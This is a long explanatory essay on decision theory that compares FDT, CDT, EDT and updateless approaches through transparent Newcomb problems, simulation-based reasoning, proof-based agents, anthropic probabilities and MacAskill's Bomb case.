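*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on LessWrong-style decision theory, separates two questions about setting an output by hand: whether the agent should cut the arrows that lead into the output, and whether it should forget the observed values of everything downstream. The second question arises because an agent can already have observed something downstream of its act in a diagram of logical dependence, whereas in physical causation everything downstream is still in its future. In Parfit's hitchhiker case, for example, the agent has already seen that they are in town, though being in town depends on whether their decision procedure leads them to pay.

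The answers combine into four options. The last column applies each of them to an agent that sees B full.

| Arrows into the output | Observed facts downstream | Choice on seeing B full |
|---|---|---|
| cut | keep | take both |
| cut | forget | take only B |
| leave in place | keep | take both |
| leave in place | forget | take only B |

If the agent leaves the arrows in place and keeps what it has observed, it is following EDT. Without some further commitment, it pays the driver or leaves the thousand only if it forgets what it has observed. Cutting the arrows makes no difference to the boxes, because nothing upstream of the output affects B except through it.

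Cutting the arrows changes the agent's choice in what the post calls logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, you discover a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is then evidence that you will live, though it does nothing to keep you alive. An agent that forgets downstream facts but leaves the arrows in place burns the money, and one that also cuts the arrows doesn't. The post's author is unsure which is right and whether an agent could ever get into this situation.

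An agent that forgets the contents of B should also forget what it inferred from them. Suppose it initially thought there was only a 0.1% chance that it was the one-boxing kind. When it sees that B is full, it concludes that there is about a 91% chance that the predictor made a mistake. If it then forgets that B is full but remembers this conclusion, it reasons that B is probably full if it takes both boxes and probably empty if it takes one. The expected payoff is then about $911,000 for two-boxing and about $91,000 for one-boxing, so the agent takes both, as it initially expected. If it instead returns to its original view of the predictor, the expected payoffs are the usual $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

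The author's own version of FDT goes further and never updates on observations, to avoid the separate problem of counting copies twice. An agent does this if it credits its decision with what all its copies do and also raises the probability of worlds that contain more copies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a fair coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice, such an agent would bet at odds of four to one on two awakenings.

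If the agent never updates on observations, forgetting downstream facts affects only what it works out by reasoning. This helps when the agent can calculate that the predictor's program outputs "fill B". An updateless agent takes both boxes if its prior includes that output. An agent that forgets downstream facts can calculate the output and still leave the thousand, because the program's output depends on the agent's own. It can't forget a digit of pi in this way, because the digit doesn't depend on anything the agent chooses. The author accepts that this version of FDT therefore wouldn't pay in the mathematical form of counterfactual mugging.

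### How to tell what depends on what

To forget everything downstream, the agent has to know what is downstream. The post's author thinks some mathematical facts cause others in a recognizable sense. For example, "my algorithm one-boxes" causes "the predictor fills the box", not the other way round. The author suggests testing for this the way statisticians find causal structure in data, by checking which facts become independent of each other once others are known.

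To reason this way, the agent must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before it knows whether they are true. Once it is certain of two facts, neither can be evidence about the other, so it might have to rewind its beliefs to an earlier state. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer, so it would at least provide a natural series of earlier states.

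Another proposal, which requires no artificial ignorance, is to count two facts as dependent if describing their shortest proofs together takes less information than describing them separately, so that having one proof helps in writing the other. The author would extend this to less rigorous arguments, since agents are often confident about mathematics without a proof. A reader pointed out that this test might detect only positive dependence, because having a proof of one fact never makes it harder to prove another.

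This is not yet a method. The same pattern of independence can fit several diagrams whose arrows point in different directions, though the author hopes that a rich enough set of facts would rule out most of them. The recipe at the end of the post still begins with an intuitive guess at the diagram. That guess is easy for the glass boxes, but if a predictor forms an impression of someone over lunch, it is not clear which of her thoughts should count as downstream of that person's decision procedure.

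### Is FDT just updatelessness?

According to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, FDT's new notion of dependence isn't what makes its followers leave the thousand. For each ordinary variable, a mechanised causal graph has an extra variable that sets how the ordinary one responds to its causes. For a decision, the extra variable is the agent's decision rule, which in this problem is the same as its policy. The prediction depends on the rule, and the agent's act depends on both the rule and what the agent sees.

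With D for the act, R for the rule and U for the payoff, the theories maximize the following quantities:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, observation)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observation)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

The quantity FDT maximizes doesn't include the observation, so in the transparent problem the rule can still affect the payoff through the prediction. FDT also differs from CDT in using a diagram that shows logical dependence as well as physical causation. MacDermott and his co-authors separate these two differences by defining theories that have only one of them. In the last column of their results, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

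| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| FDT that updates | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

All three updateless theories take one box when the boxes are transparent, while all three that update take both. Logical dependence matters in the twin case, because changing one player's rule doesn't physically change the other's. To become updateless, an agent has to choose a rule and also stop conditioning on what it sees. If it chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing B full, it still takes both boxes.

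So agents who follow FDT know what the box holds but don't condition on it. They do see the million and reason that two-boxing would have left B empty, but they reach that conclusion by setting aside what they saw.

Logical dependence still matters, though. In MacDermott and colleagues' diagram, an updateless CDT agent leaves the thousand only because its rule was physically in place before the predictor examined it. The agent would take both boxes if it supposed only that its rule changes now. FDT avoids this timing problem because a mathematical function doesn't start returning a given output at any particular time.

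This advantage comes with what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem. A follower of CDT could in principle learn what acts cause by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results. A follower of updateless EDT could observe which rules go with which payoffs. But a follower of FDT needs to know what would happen if a function returned a different output than it does. No experiment can test this, and there is no theory of how else to find out. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the Smoking Lesion, which many philosophers think are poorly defined.

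### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If a decision procedure returns "take only B" on a given input, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To consider a different output, a follower of FDT has to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. It could be used to calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so their formula takes the diagram of dependence as given. They call finding that diagram perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

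Schwarz doubts that the problem has a solution of the kind they need. When mathematicians suppose something in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, it would be true on this understanding that B would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, and also true that B would contain a million, or a round square. The supposition would then give the agent no guidance.

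One could try to stop the falsehood from spreading by having the agent remain certain of elementary arithmetic while it supposes a different output. But elementary arithmetic implies that the procedure doesn't return that output, so the agent would be certain of some axioms and also of something they rule out. Its degrees of belief would then no longer be probabilities in the usual sense. Schwarz points out that this also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce supports FDT as well as CDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preference, but it assumes that the agent's degrees of belief are still probabilities when it supposes something.

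His remaining worry is how much else should change. We have reasonable models for supposing that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but a claim about what a function returns applies to every time and place. If the agent supposes that FDT returns "take both" for one problem, it is unclear whether it should hold fixed what FDT returns for others. If it doesn't, it might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this in the transparent problem by giving the outputs on "full" and "empty" separate variables, so that changing one doesn't change the other. They build this separation into the diagram without deriving it.

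The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how open the question is even for a simple sum. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might subtract the same amounts from both sides and conclude that 0 does not equal 0, or might imagine that addition works normally except for this pair of numbers. Only the second version leaves a recognizable world, but the supposition itself gives no reason to prefer it.

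Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial must be impossible. A follower of FDT doesn't need a general theory of such reasoning. It only needs to answer questions like how the prediction would differ if its decision procedure returned something else, and people answer such questions well enough when they notice that someone is predicting them.

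An agent that hasn't yet found out what it will do can treat its output as an open question, as mathematicians treat the twin prime conjecture. But a follower of FDT who understands the theory is nearly certain that it will leave the thousand, so supposing that it takes both boxes is more like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5 than like wondering about twin primes. People do make sense of "if I were the sort to take both, she would have known", but that may be because they are imagining a different person rather than different mathematics.

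Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use the easier supposition that the agent is the kind that takes both boxes on seeing B full. Such agents exist, so the supposition isn't impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, and reject it because the predictor examined the function the agent really has. The agent would have to imagine that every predictor had responded as if the real function behaved like the imagined one, and would then be supposing something impossible again.

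This reply seems weak for the glass boxes. If the agent supposes that it had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that agent and foreseen its choice, and no mathematical fact would have to change. The agent must still leave what it has seen out of its reasoning, but FDT requires that too. The reply is stronger when the agent's procedure also runs somewhere with no physical connection to the agent. If a twin in another galaxy happens to run the same program, supposing that the agent had been different doesn't imply that the twin would have been different too.

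Defenders of CDT also rely on an awkward supposition, that the agent acts differently while its decision procedure stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, though the sum is still 7336. But calculators do sometimes malfunction, so what a follower of CDT imagines is at least possible.

### Who is running the same procedure?

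Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, a follower of FDT would need to know which things in the world compute its decision procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that often there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If people there read the minus sign as we do, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, but if they read it the opposite way, it just adds the numbers, as ours does. Both devices are just physical processes, and which algorithm each runs depends on how people read the display.

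In the same way, whether the predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure might depend on how we interpret the simulation, in which case a follower of FDT should one-box on one interpretation and two-box on another. If we use a generous standard for what counts as running an algorithm, some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure step for step. A follower of FDT would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different choice.

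The calculator example is a weaker objection to FDT than it looks. Anyone who knows what our calculator shows for a sum can work out what the foreign one shows, whatever we call the algorithm. That kind of connection could be enough for an FDT agent, which only needs to know how the contents of B correspond to its output. But MacAskill expects any account of such connections to face the same difficulty, and the economy example supports him. Almost any two complicated processes are connected under some interpretation, so finding one such interpretation isn't enough.

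He also points out that a predictor needn't model the agent's reasoning. She might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. On the most natural interpretation of FDT, this is a mere statistical regularity, so the agent should take both boxes. FDT would then recommend one-boxing with only some predictors, even though the usual argument for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. MacAskill concludes that FDT is not yet a complete theory because it lacks an account of dependence.

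A defender of FDT can accept two-boxing when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. An English follower of FDT who leaves the thousand is still English, so its box is empty. This answer seems reasonable, though it means that FDT recommends one-boxing with fewer predictors.

Replying to MacAskill, Demski says that FDT was partly an umbrella term for a family of theories and deliberately left details open. He thinks UDT is clearer, because "best policy by the prior" has a definite meaning for a single agent in a well-specified problem, without referring to impossible outputs. That seems right for the transparent problem, whose description gives the probability of a full box for each policy. But when a description doesn't specify how the prediction depends on the policy, someone has to supply those probabilities, and an updateless agent faces the same questions as a follower of FDT.

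### Deciding by proof

Some researchers have tried to avoid supposing anything impossible by building agents that rely only on proofs. The agent is a program that can read its own source code. A second program describes the boxes and the predictor and returns the payoff. To keep the example simple, assume that the predictor never errs and that the agent takes both boxes if B is empty. On the input "full", the agent proceeds as follows:

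1. List the possible payoffs from highest to lowest: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0.
2. For each payoff in turn, search for a proof that if the agent's output on "full" is a certain act, it gets that payoff.
3. Perform the first act for which the search succeeds.

The search for $1,001,000 fails. If the agent found a proof that taking both yields this amount, it would take both, and the predictor would have left B empty. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which can't happen if the agent's axioms are true. The search for $1,000,000 succeeds because the agent can run the second program with "take only B" in place of its own output and see the result, so the agent takes only B and leaves the thousand.

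As in FDT, the agent treats the observation as an input to its procedure, not as a premise in its reasoning. If it added "B is full" to its axioms, it could immediately prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it would take both. The predictor runs the same program on the input "full", so it would predict this and leave B empty. The agent would therefore act on the axiom only in the predictor's simulation, where the axiom is false.

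Other ways of using proofs can go badly wrong. Suppose the agent stops searching once it has proved a payoff for each act, then picks the act with the higher payoff. Let S be the statement "if I take both, I get $1,000, and if I take only B, I get $0." If the agent found a proof of S first, it would take both, find B empty and get $1,000, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because in the logic used for proofs, a conditional with a false condition counts as true. So if the agent finds a proof of S, S is true.

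By Löb's theorem, a system of axioms that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. An agent that searches in an unlucky order can therefore find a genuine proof of S and take both boxes. It never tries taking only B, so nothing it learns afterwards will correct it.

A strange-looking rule prevents this. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not perform some act, and if it can, it performs that act at once. If its axioms are true, no such proof can exist, because finding one would make the conclusion false. S therefore can't be proved either, because the agent can easily prove that taking only B yields $1,000,000, and together with S this would prove that it doesn't take only B. Working down from the highest payoff also avoids the problem, because the agent acts on a proof only by making its condition true.

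These repairs let the agent choose well, but they don't explain what would have happened if it had chosen otherwise. Once the agent has left the thousand, anyone can prove that if it took both boxes, it received ten billion dollars, because an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Demski notes that EDT has similar trouble when the agent is a program that can prove too much about its own acts. The method also requires a complete description of the predictor. An agent that only thinks the predictor is probably accurate can put its probabilities into the second program and prove things about average payoffs. But it must first decide how likely B is to be full given each output, including the one it will never return.

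## Could the agent one-box because it may itself be part of the prediction?

A follower of FDT disregards what it sees in box B when it compares its options, but an agent may have a reason to leave the thousand even if it takes what it sees into account. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent facing a full box and records its choice. An agent that sees the million then can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. The agent can therefore condition on everything it sees, choose by causal effects as CDT requires, and still have a reason to take only B. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this for the opaque box in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), as a way to one-box without believing that the future affects the past.

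Suppose that B is full if and only if the simulation leaves the thousand, and that the agent wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. It expects the real agent to take only B if B is full, and both boxes otherwise. If the agent is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking both means that the real agent finds B empty and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, a loss of $999,000. Let s be the probability that the agent is the simulation. One-boxing is better when

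s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

or when s is above 0.1%. The agent doesn't have to trust the real agent to leave the thousand. If it expects the real agent to take both boxes, the loss rises to $1,000,000 and the threshold hardly moves.

An agent that expects to one-box would see a full box once in the simulation and once in reality, so it seems natural for it to assign equal probability to being in each. One-boxing is then worth $499,000 more than two-boxing. An agent that expects to take both boxes should think it much more likely that it is in the simulation, because the predictor would normally leave its real box empty. If the predictor mistakenly fills the real box one time in a hundred, such an agent should be about 99% sure that it is the simulation, which gives it an even stronger reason to take only B.

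In FDT, one output determines both the prediction and the real act. An agent that may itself be part of the prediction affects only one of these and doesn't know which, so it never has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true.

### Which simulations does the predictor run?

A predictor could simulate the agent once, or twice, with B full in one simulation and empty in the other. It could also run the second simulation only if the first gives a mismatch, meaning that the agent takes both boxes when B is full or only B when it is empty. For some agents, the simulations don't determine whether to fill B, so the predictor uses a default. The table shows what happens to the real box.

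| Agent | One run, B full | One run, B empty | Two runs | Second run if needed, B full first | Second run if needed, B empty first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always one-boxes | full | full | full | full | full |
| always two-boxes | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| one-boxes only on seeing B full | full | empty | default | full | empty |
| one-boxes only on seeing B empty | empty | full | default | default | default |

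One run with B full gives Drescher's fill rule, and two runs with an empty default give Meacham's stingy predictor.

The simulation argument adapts to the fill rule, as a solution should. If the predictor simulates the agent only in front of an empty box, an agent that sees a full box knows it is real and takes both. An agent that sees an empty box may be the simulation, so it leaves the thousand. These choices are the contrary policy, which is the best one under that rule.

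The stingy predictor is a harder case for the argument. Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes whatever it sees. One-boxing in one simulation wouldn't get B filled, because the agent would still two-box in the other. CDT gives the agent no reason to change either choice, so the agent keeps a policy worth $11,000 when always one-boxing is worth $990,000. UDT1 also evaluates one output at a time, so it can fail in the same way.

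### May the predictor deceive the simulation?

The usual description of the problem makes the agent certain that B is full. If the predictor gives the simulated agent the same certainty, that agent may be wrong. Subjective-state calibration, the stricter alternative to observation calibration, forbids this, so the predictor has to simulate an agent that knows it might be simulated.

This changes what the agent should believe about the money. With an error rate of 1%, an agent that expects to one-box should be 99.5% confident that the real box is full or soon will be. An agent that expects to two-box should be only about 2% confident of this, although it sees the same thing.

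One could object that this is no longer the transparent Newcomb problem, which stipulates that the agent sees the real box and knows what is in it. A defender can reply that no agent is entitled to be certain of this if a predictor might be simulating it. The reply works when the agent knows that the predictor uses simulations, but it doesn't show that every reliable predictor uses them.

Under the stricter requirement, simulations affect what the agent should believe even if the predictor ignores their results. Suppose the predictor runs 1,000 extra simulations of this kind. The probability that the agent is in the one simulation the predictor uses then falls to just below 0.1%. The probability of being the real agent falls by the same proportion, so the extra simulations aren't a reason to take both boxes. The agent should still one-box if it is more than 1/999 as likely to be in the simulation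 the predictor uses as in front of the real boxes.

### When CDT endorses the best policy

The agreement between CDT and the best policy is an instance of a more general result. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit it to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who published it in 1997. It concerns an agent that may face a choice several times, perhaps as a simulation, and makes these assumptions:

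- The agent has no memory of earlier choices, so its act depends only on what it now observes.
- The agent and all its copies follow the same policy and can randomize independently.
- Other parts of the world depend on the policy only through what these copies do.
- The expected number of choices is finite, and utility depends on how things end.

The agent then needs probabilities for where it is. A rule called generalized thirding sets

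P(situation i, given observation o) = (expected number of times i occurs with o) / (expected number of times the agent observes o)

The theorem is that CDT with these probabilities endorses every policy that is best according to the prior. "Endorses" means that if the agent expects to follow the policy in all its other choices, no available act has better causal effects than the acts the policy prescribes.

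To see why, suppose that on some observation the policy sometimes prescribes act a, but CDT prefers act b. Now suppose the policy is changed to choose b slightly more often and a slightly less. For a small enough change, the gain in expected utility is proportional to a sum over the situations the agent might be in. Each term is the expected number of times the situation occurs, multiplied by what b would causally gain over a there. CDT's preference for b is based on the same sum, up to a constant factor, so the sum is positive. The changed policy is therefore better, and the original can't have been the best.

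The theorem also covers counterfactual mugging, if the predictor simulates the agent when the coin lands heads. An agent asked for $100 then gives even odds to being that simulation. If it is the simulation, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. Paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950, which is also what an updateless agent calculates from its prior.

But CDT can also endorse bad policies. Suppose a driver can't tell two junctions apart. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best policy is always to drive on. But a driver who expects always to turn off is certain to be at the first junction, and thinks driving on would only lead to turning off at the second. So CDT endorses always turning off as well as always driving on.

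*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies CDT endorses in this way are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of a maximization problem, which are roughly the points where no small change gives a first-order improvement. The best policy is always one of them, but an agent needs another way to identify it.

### Why EDT counts copies twice

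The theorem depends on how the agent divides its probability between copies. Cooper and his co-authors illustrate this with an opaque box, B, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills B at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills B if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer thinks that facing the choice is no evidence about the coin, and so puts the probability of being the simulation at 1/4. A thirder gives the three situations equal probability, and so puts it at 1/3.

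Both kinds of agent should one-box here, but they can disagree if the predictor rarely runs the simulation and is barely better than chance. With an opaque box, one-boxing is the best policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. The table gives the accuracy above which each kind one-boxes.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50.10% | 50.05% |
| EDT | 50.05% | 50.025% |

A halfer who follows CDT is too reluctant to one-box. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains why this happens in games where the payoffs from separate choices add up. A halfer gives too little weight to choices that come up alongside many others, while a thirder who follows CDT gives each choice the weight it has in the prior expected payoff. The opaque problem is such a game, because the million depends only on the simulation's choice and the thousand only on the real agent's.

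EDT has the opposite problem. An agent that follows EDT already takes the simulation's action into account when it evaluates its own choice, so thirding makes it count the simulation twice.

The error is much larger in a case with a calculator. An agent gives a mathematical statement a probability of 50% and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator indicates that the statement is true, and the agent can make a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. There are N copies of the agent across a vast universe, each with its own calculator, and the agent cares about their total winnings.

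The agent updates to 99%. It then reasons that 99% of the copies will see the same result and bet if the statement is true, but only 1% will if it is false. By EDT, betting is worth

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about $0.88N

so it accepts odds of 1,000 to 1 when its evidence supports only 99 to 1. If it used its original 50% instead, betting would lose about $4.50 × N, and it would refuse. A follower of CDT can safely update, because it considers only its own bet and expects to lose about $9.

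An agent that doesn't update avoids this error, but it also doesn't need the simulation argument to leave the thousand behind. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends keeping both EDT and the update against critics who consider double-counting a decisive objection. The critics also object that such agents are open to Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts separately but that together guarantee a loss.

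Double-counting does no harm in the transparent problem itself. With an error rate of 1%, a follower of EDT who thinks it may be the simulation values one-boxing at about $995,000. It values two-boxing at only about $21,000, because two-boxing would be evidence that it is the simulation and that the real box will be empty. The simulation argument therefore leads followers of EDT to leave the $1,000 too.

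### Predictors that don't simulate

Aaronson argues that any reliable predictor has to create a copy of the agent, because the agent could base the choice on anything. He imagines a person who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, notices that the letters in their names add up to an odd number, and takes one box for that reason. He thinks a predictor that could foresee this could predict everything else about the person. He calls predicting the choice "you-complete" and defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour.

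Some of Aaronson's readers replied that the predictor only has to foresee one choice, which may depend on only a small part of the brain. One added that if his solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether someone had heard of it and accepted it. This objection seems right. Even a psychologist with a questionnaire could be right 60% of the time, which is far more accurate than a predictor needs to be for one-boxing to be the better policy, and the people answering it would have no reason to think they might be part of the prediction.

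Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could nonetheless think of itself as possibly being the prediction. If something will do exactly what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy, however it works inside. They extend this to things that depend on the agent's policy only loosely. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent each time with probability

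1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same thing would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT then endorses three policies: always testifying, staying silent about 36% of the time, and staying silent about 88% of the time. Staying silent 88% of the time is the best possible policy, worth about 2.19, but staying silent 36% of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68.

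A more general version of their method works whenever the dependence is differentiable, and they apply it separately to each possible observation. It can therefore recommend leaving the thousand after the agent sees that the other box is full, even if the predictor never simulates anyone. But they set out to find beliefs that would make CDT agree with the best policy. An agent that knows the predictor used a questionnaire has no ordinary evidence that it might be the prediction, so these beliefs seem to be derived from the policy they are supposed to justify.

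The method also fails when the prediction changes abruptly with the agent's probability of one-boxing. Suppose an infallible predictor fills B if the agent, on seeing it full, would one-box with a probability of at least one half. The best policy is to one-box exactly half the time, for an average of $1,000,500. CDT endorses randomizing only if both acts look equally good, which requires the agent to assign a particular probability to being the simulation. That probability depends on how much money is in the boxes, but the amounts shouldn't affect how likely the agent thinks it is to be the simulation.

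Cooper and his co-authors prove that if such jumps are possible, no theory of where one is that meets two modest conditions can always make CDT endorse the best policy. First, the theory must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and treat the agent's act as making that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no probability to situations that can't occur.

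### Whose money does the simulation want?

After Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* appeared, one reader asked what the simulation would find when it opened the box. Another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it had its answer.

These questions matter if the agent is strictly selfish and wants money only for whoever is doing its present thinking. Such an agent should take both boxes even if it is the simulation. If the predictor stops the run, it gets nothing whatever it chooses. If the simulation continues and the agent can spend simulated dollars, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more there too.

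Aaronson assumes that even a simulated agent wants to maximize the real agent's earnings. This is natural if the agent's goal is for a certain person to get rich, since a faithful simulation would share that goal, but less natural if the goal is "that I get rich". Still, a little concern for the real agent is enough. At even odds of being the simulation, the agent should one-box if it values a dollar for the real agent at more than about a tenth of a cent for itself. But an agent with no such concern would have to acquire it, which would change what it wants, as gratitude does in the desert problem.

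### Agents that know they are real

The simulation might also have no experiences. A real agent that feels the warmth of the room could then conclude that it is real and take both boxes. But the simulation would go through the corresponding steps, report the same warmth and take both boxes too, so the predictor would leave B empty. The real agent would be right that it is real, but agents that reason this way would rarely see the million. They could avoid this by treating anything that behaves like them as something they might be, even if it has no experiences. But the simulation argument was attractive because it let agents condition on all their evidence, and this would require them to ignore some of it.

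A less mysterious difference can cause the same trouble. Cooper and his co-authors mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can see from her shoes which one she is, so she no longer thinks her act might be her sister's. CDT then tells her to defect, even though the twins' choices may depend on each other as much as before.

A predictor that relies on simulations has to prevent agents from noticing such differences. Otherwise it would be wrong about a follower of CDT, who would one-box in the simulation, two-box in reality and leave with $1,001,000. So if an agent knows that the predictor uses simulations and has a good record even with followers of CDT, the agent has reason to doubt that it can tell whether it is real.

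Because the threshold is so low, even a 1% chance that the predictor simulates agents in front of full boxes makes one-boxing better. But if the agent learns that the predictor only studied its source code or gave it a questionnaire, and is certain that it is looking at the real million, CDT and EDT again recommend taking both boxes.

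## Must a rational agent refuse a certain loss?

An agent that is certain it sees the real million doesn't need CDT or EDT to know that two boxes hold more money than one. MacAskill generalizes this into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent to choose the act with the most utility when it is certain of the state of the world and of the utility each act would bring. He thinks every plausible decision theory should respect this principle, because an agent that knows all the payoffs doesn't need a formula for expected utility.

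Guaranteed Payoffs alone therefore requires an agent who sees the full box to take both boxes. A one-boxer has to reject the principle, restrict it, or deny that it applies. It doesn't apply to an agent that thinks it may be a simulation, because that agent isn't certain of the payoffs. An agent that values keeping its promises can obey the principle and still leave the thousand. Resolute choosers, updateless agents and followers of FDT can't use either defence, so they have to reject or restrict the principle.

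One could object that nobody is ever completely certain what is in a box. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever it counts as evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The second reply is enough here, because an agent that is 99.99% sure that B is full whichever act it chooses still expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes.

Several of MacAskill's readers offered the desert problem as a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. At the cash machine, the agent is already safe and is certain that paying will cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, so the principle forbids paying. Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if it calls the coin correctly and owes $1 if it doesn't, but a predictor pays the winnings only if it expects that the agent would pay after losing. An agent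 with a policy of paying gains $0.50 on average. An agent that obeys Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so it never collects when it wins.

These examples show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, which two-boxers already admit. But in MacAskill's own example, breaking it leads to a death.

### A bomb in plain sight

In MacAskill's case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note explaining this. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor.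 CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left.

Whether MacAskill's bomb case counts against FDT depends on what the simulated agent saw, which Wei Dai points out MacAskill doesn't specify. If it saw no bomb, the agent can adopt the policy of taking Left unless there is a bomb in it. The predictor will then expect Left and almost always leave that box empty, and in the rare case of an error the agent pays $100 and lives. Updateless agents and followers of FDT would then take Right on seeing the bomb, so the case is no objection to their theories.

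The note is also a problem. One reader of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) showed that an agent could do the opposite of the prediction in the note. If the predictor always left truthful notes, she would always be wrong about that agent, so her error rate could not be one in a trillion trillion.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) fixes both defects the same way Drescher's fill rule fixed the glass-box problem. The predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and puts a bomb there if she predicts that the agent would take Right. The rest of this section uses that rule. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death, and suppose the agent takes Left whenever it is empty.

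| On seeing a bomb in Left | Expected loss by the prior | Loss after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| take Left | D / 10^24 | D |
| take Right | about $100 | $100 |

Judged by the probabilities before the agent sees the bomb, taking Left is the better policy unless D, the loss from burning measured in dollars, is more than about $10^26. If a trillion trillion agents with that policy faced the problem, about one would burn and the others would save $100 each. Once an agent sees the bomb, taking Right is better by D minus $100.

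Even the prior would favour Right if no sum of money made up for death, but people accept far greater risks of death for far less than $100 when they cross a road to a cheaper shop. One of MacAskill's readers suspects that the example gets its force from a general difficulty with tiny chances of disaster. He thinks most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had the same tiny chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate.

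If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of taking Left loses $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right on seeing the fine loses $99. So under the best policy, an agent that sees the fine takes Left and pays $1,000 when it could have paid $100. This is much less shocking than burning to death, but it still looks like a mistake. The horror of the original case exaggerates the objection but doesn't fully account for it.

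### How close is Bomb to the full box?

The table compares the two cases for an agent that follows the best policy.

| | Full box | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | a million in B | a bomb in Left |
| What the best policy assigns | leave the thousand | take Left |
| Certain cost of doing so | $1,000 | D minus $100 |
| Gain elsewhere in the prior | $999,000 in 98% of cases | $100 in nearly every case |
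| How often such an agent sees this | 99 times in 100 | once in a trillion trillion |
| How it ends up | with $1,000,000 | dead |

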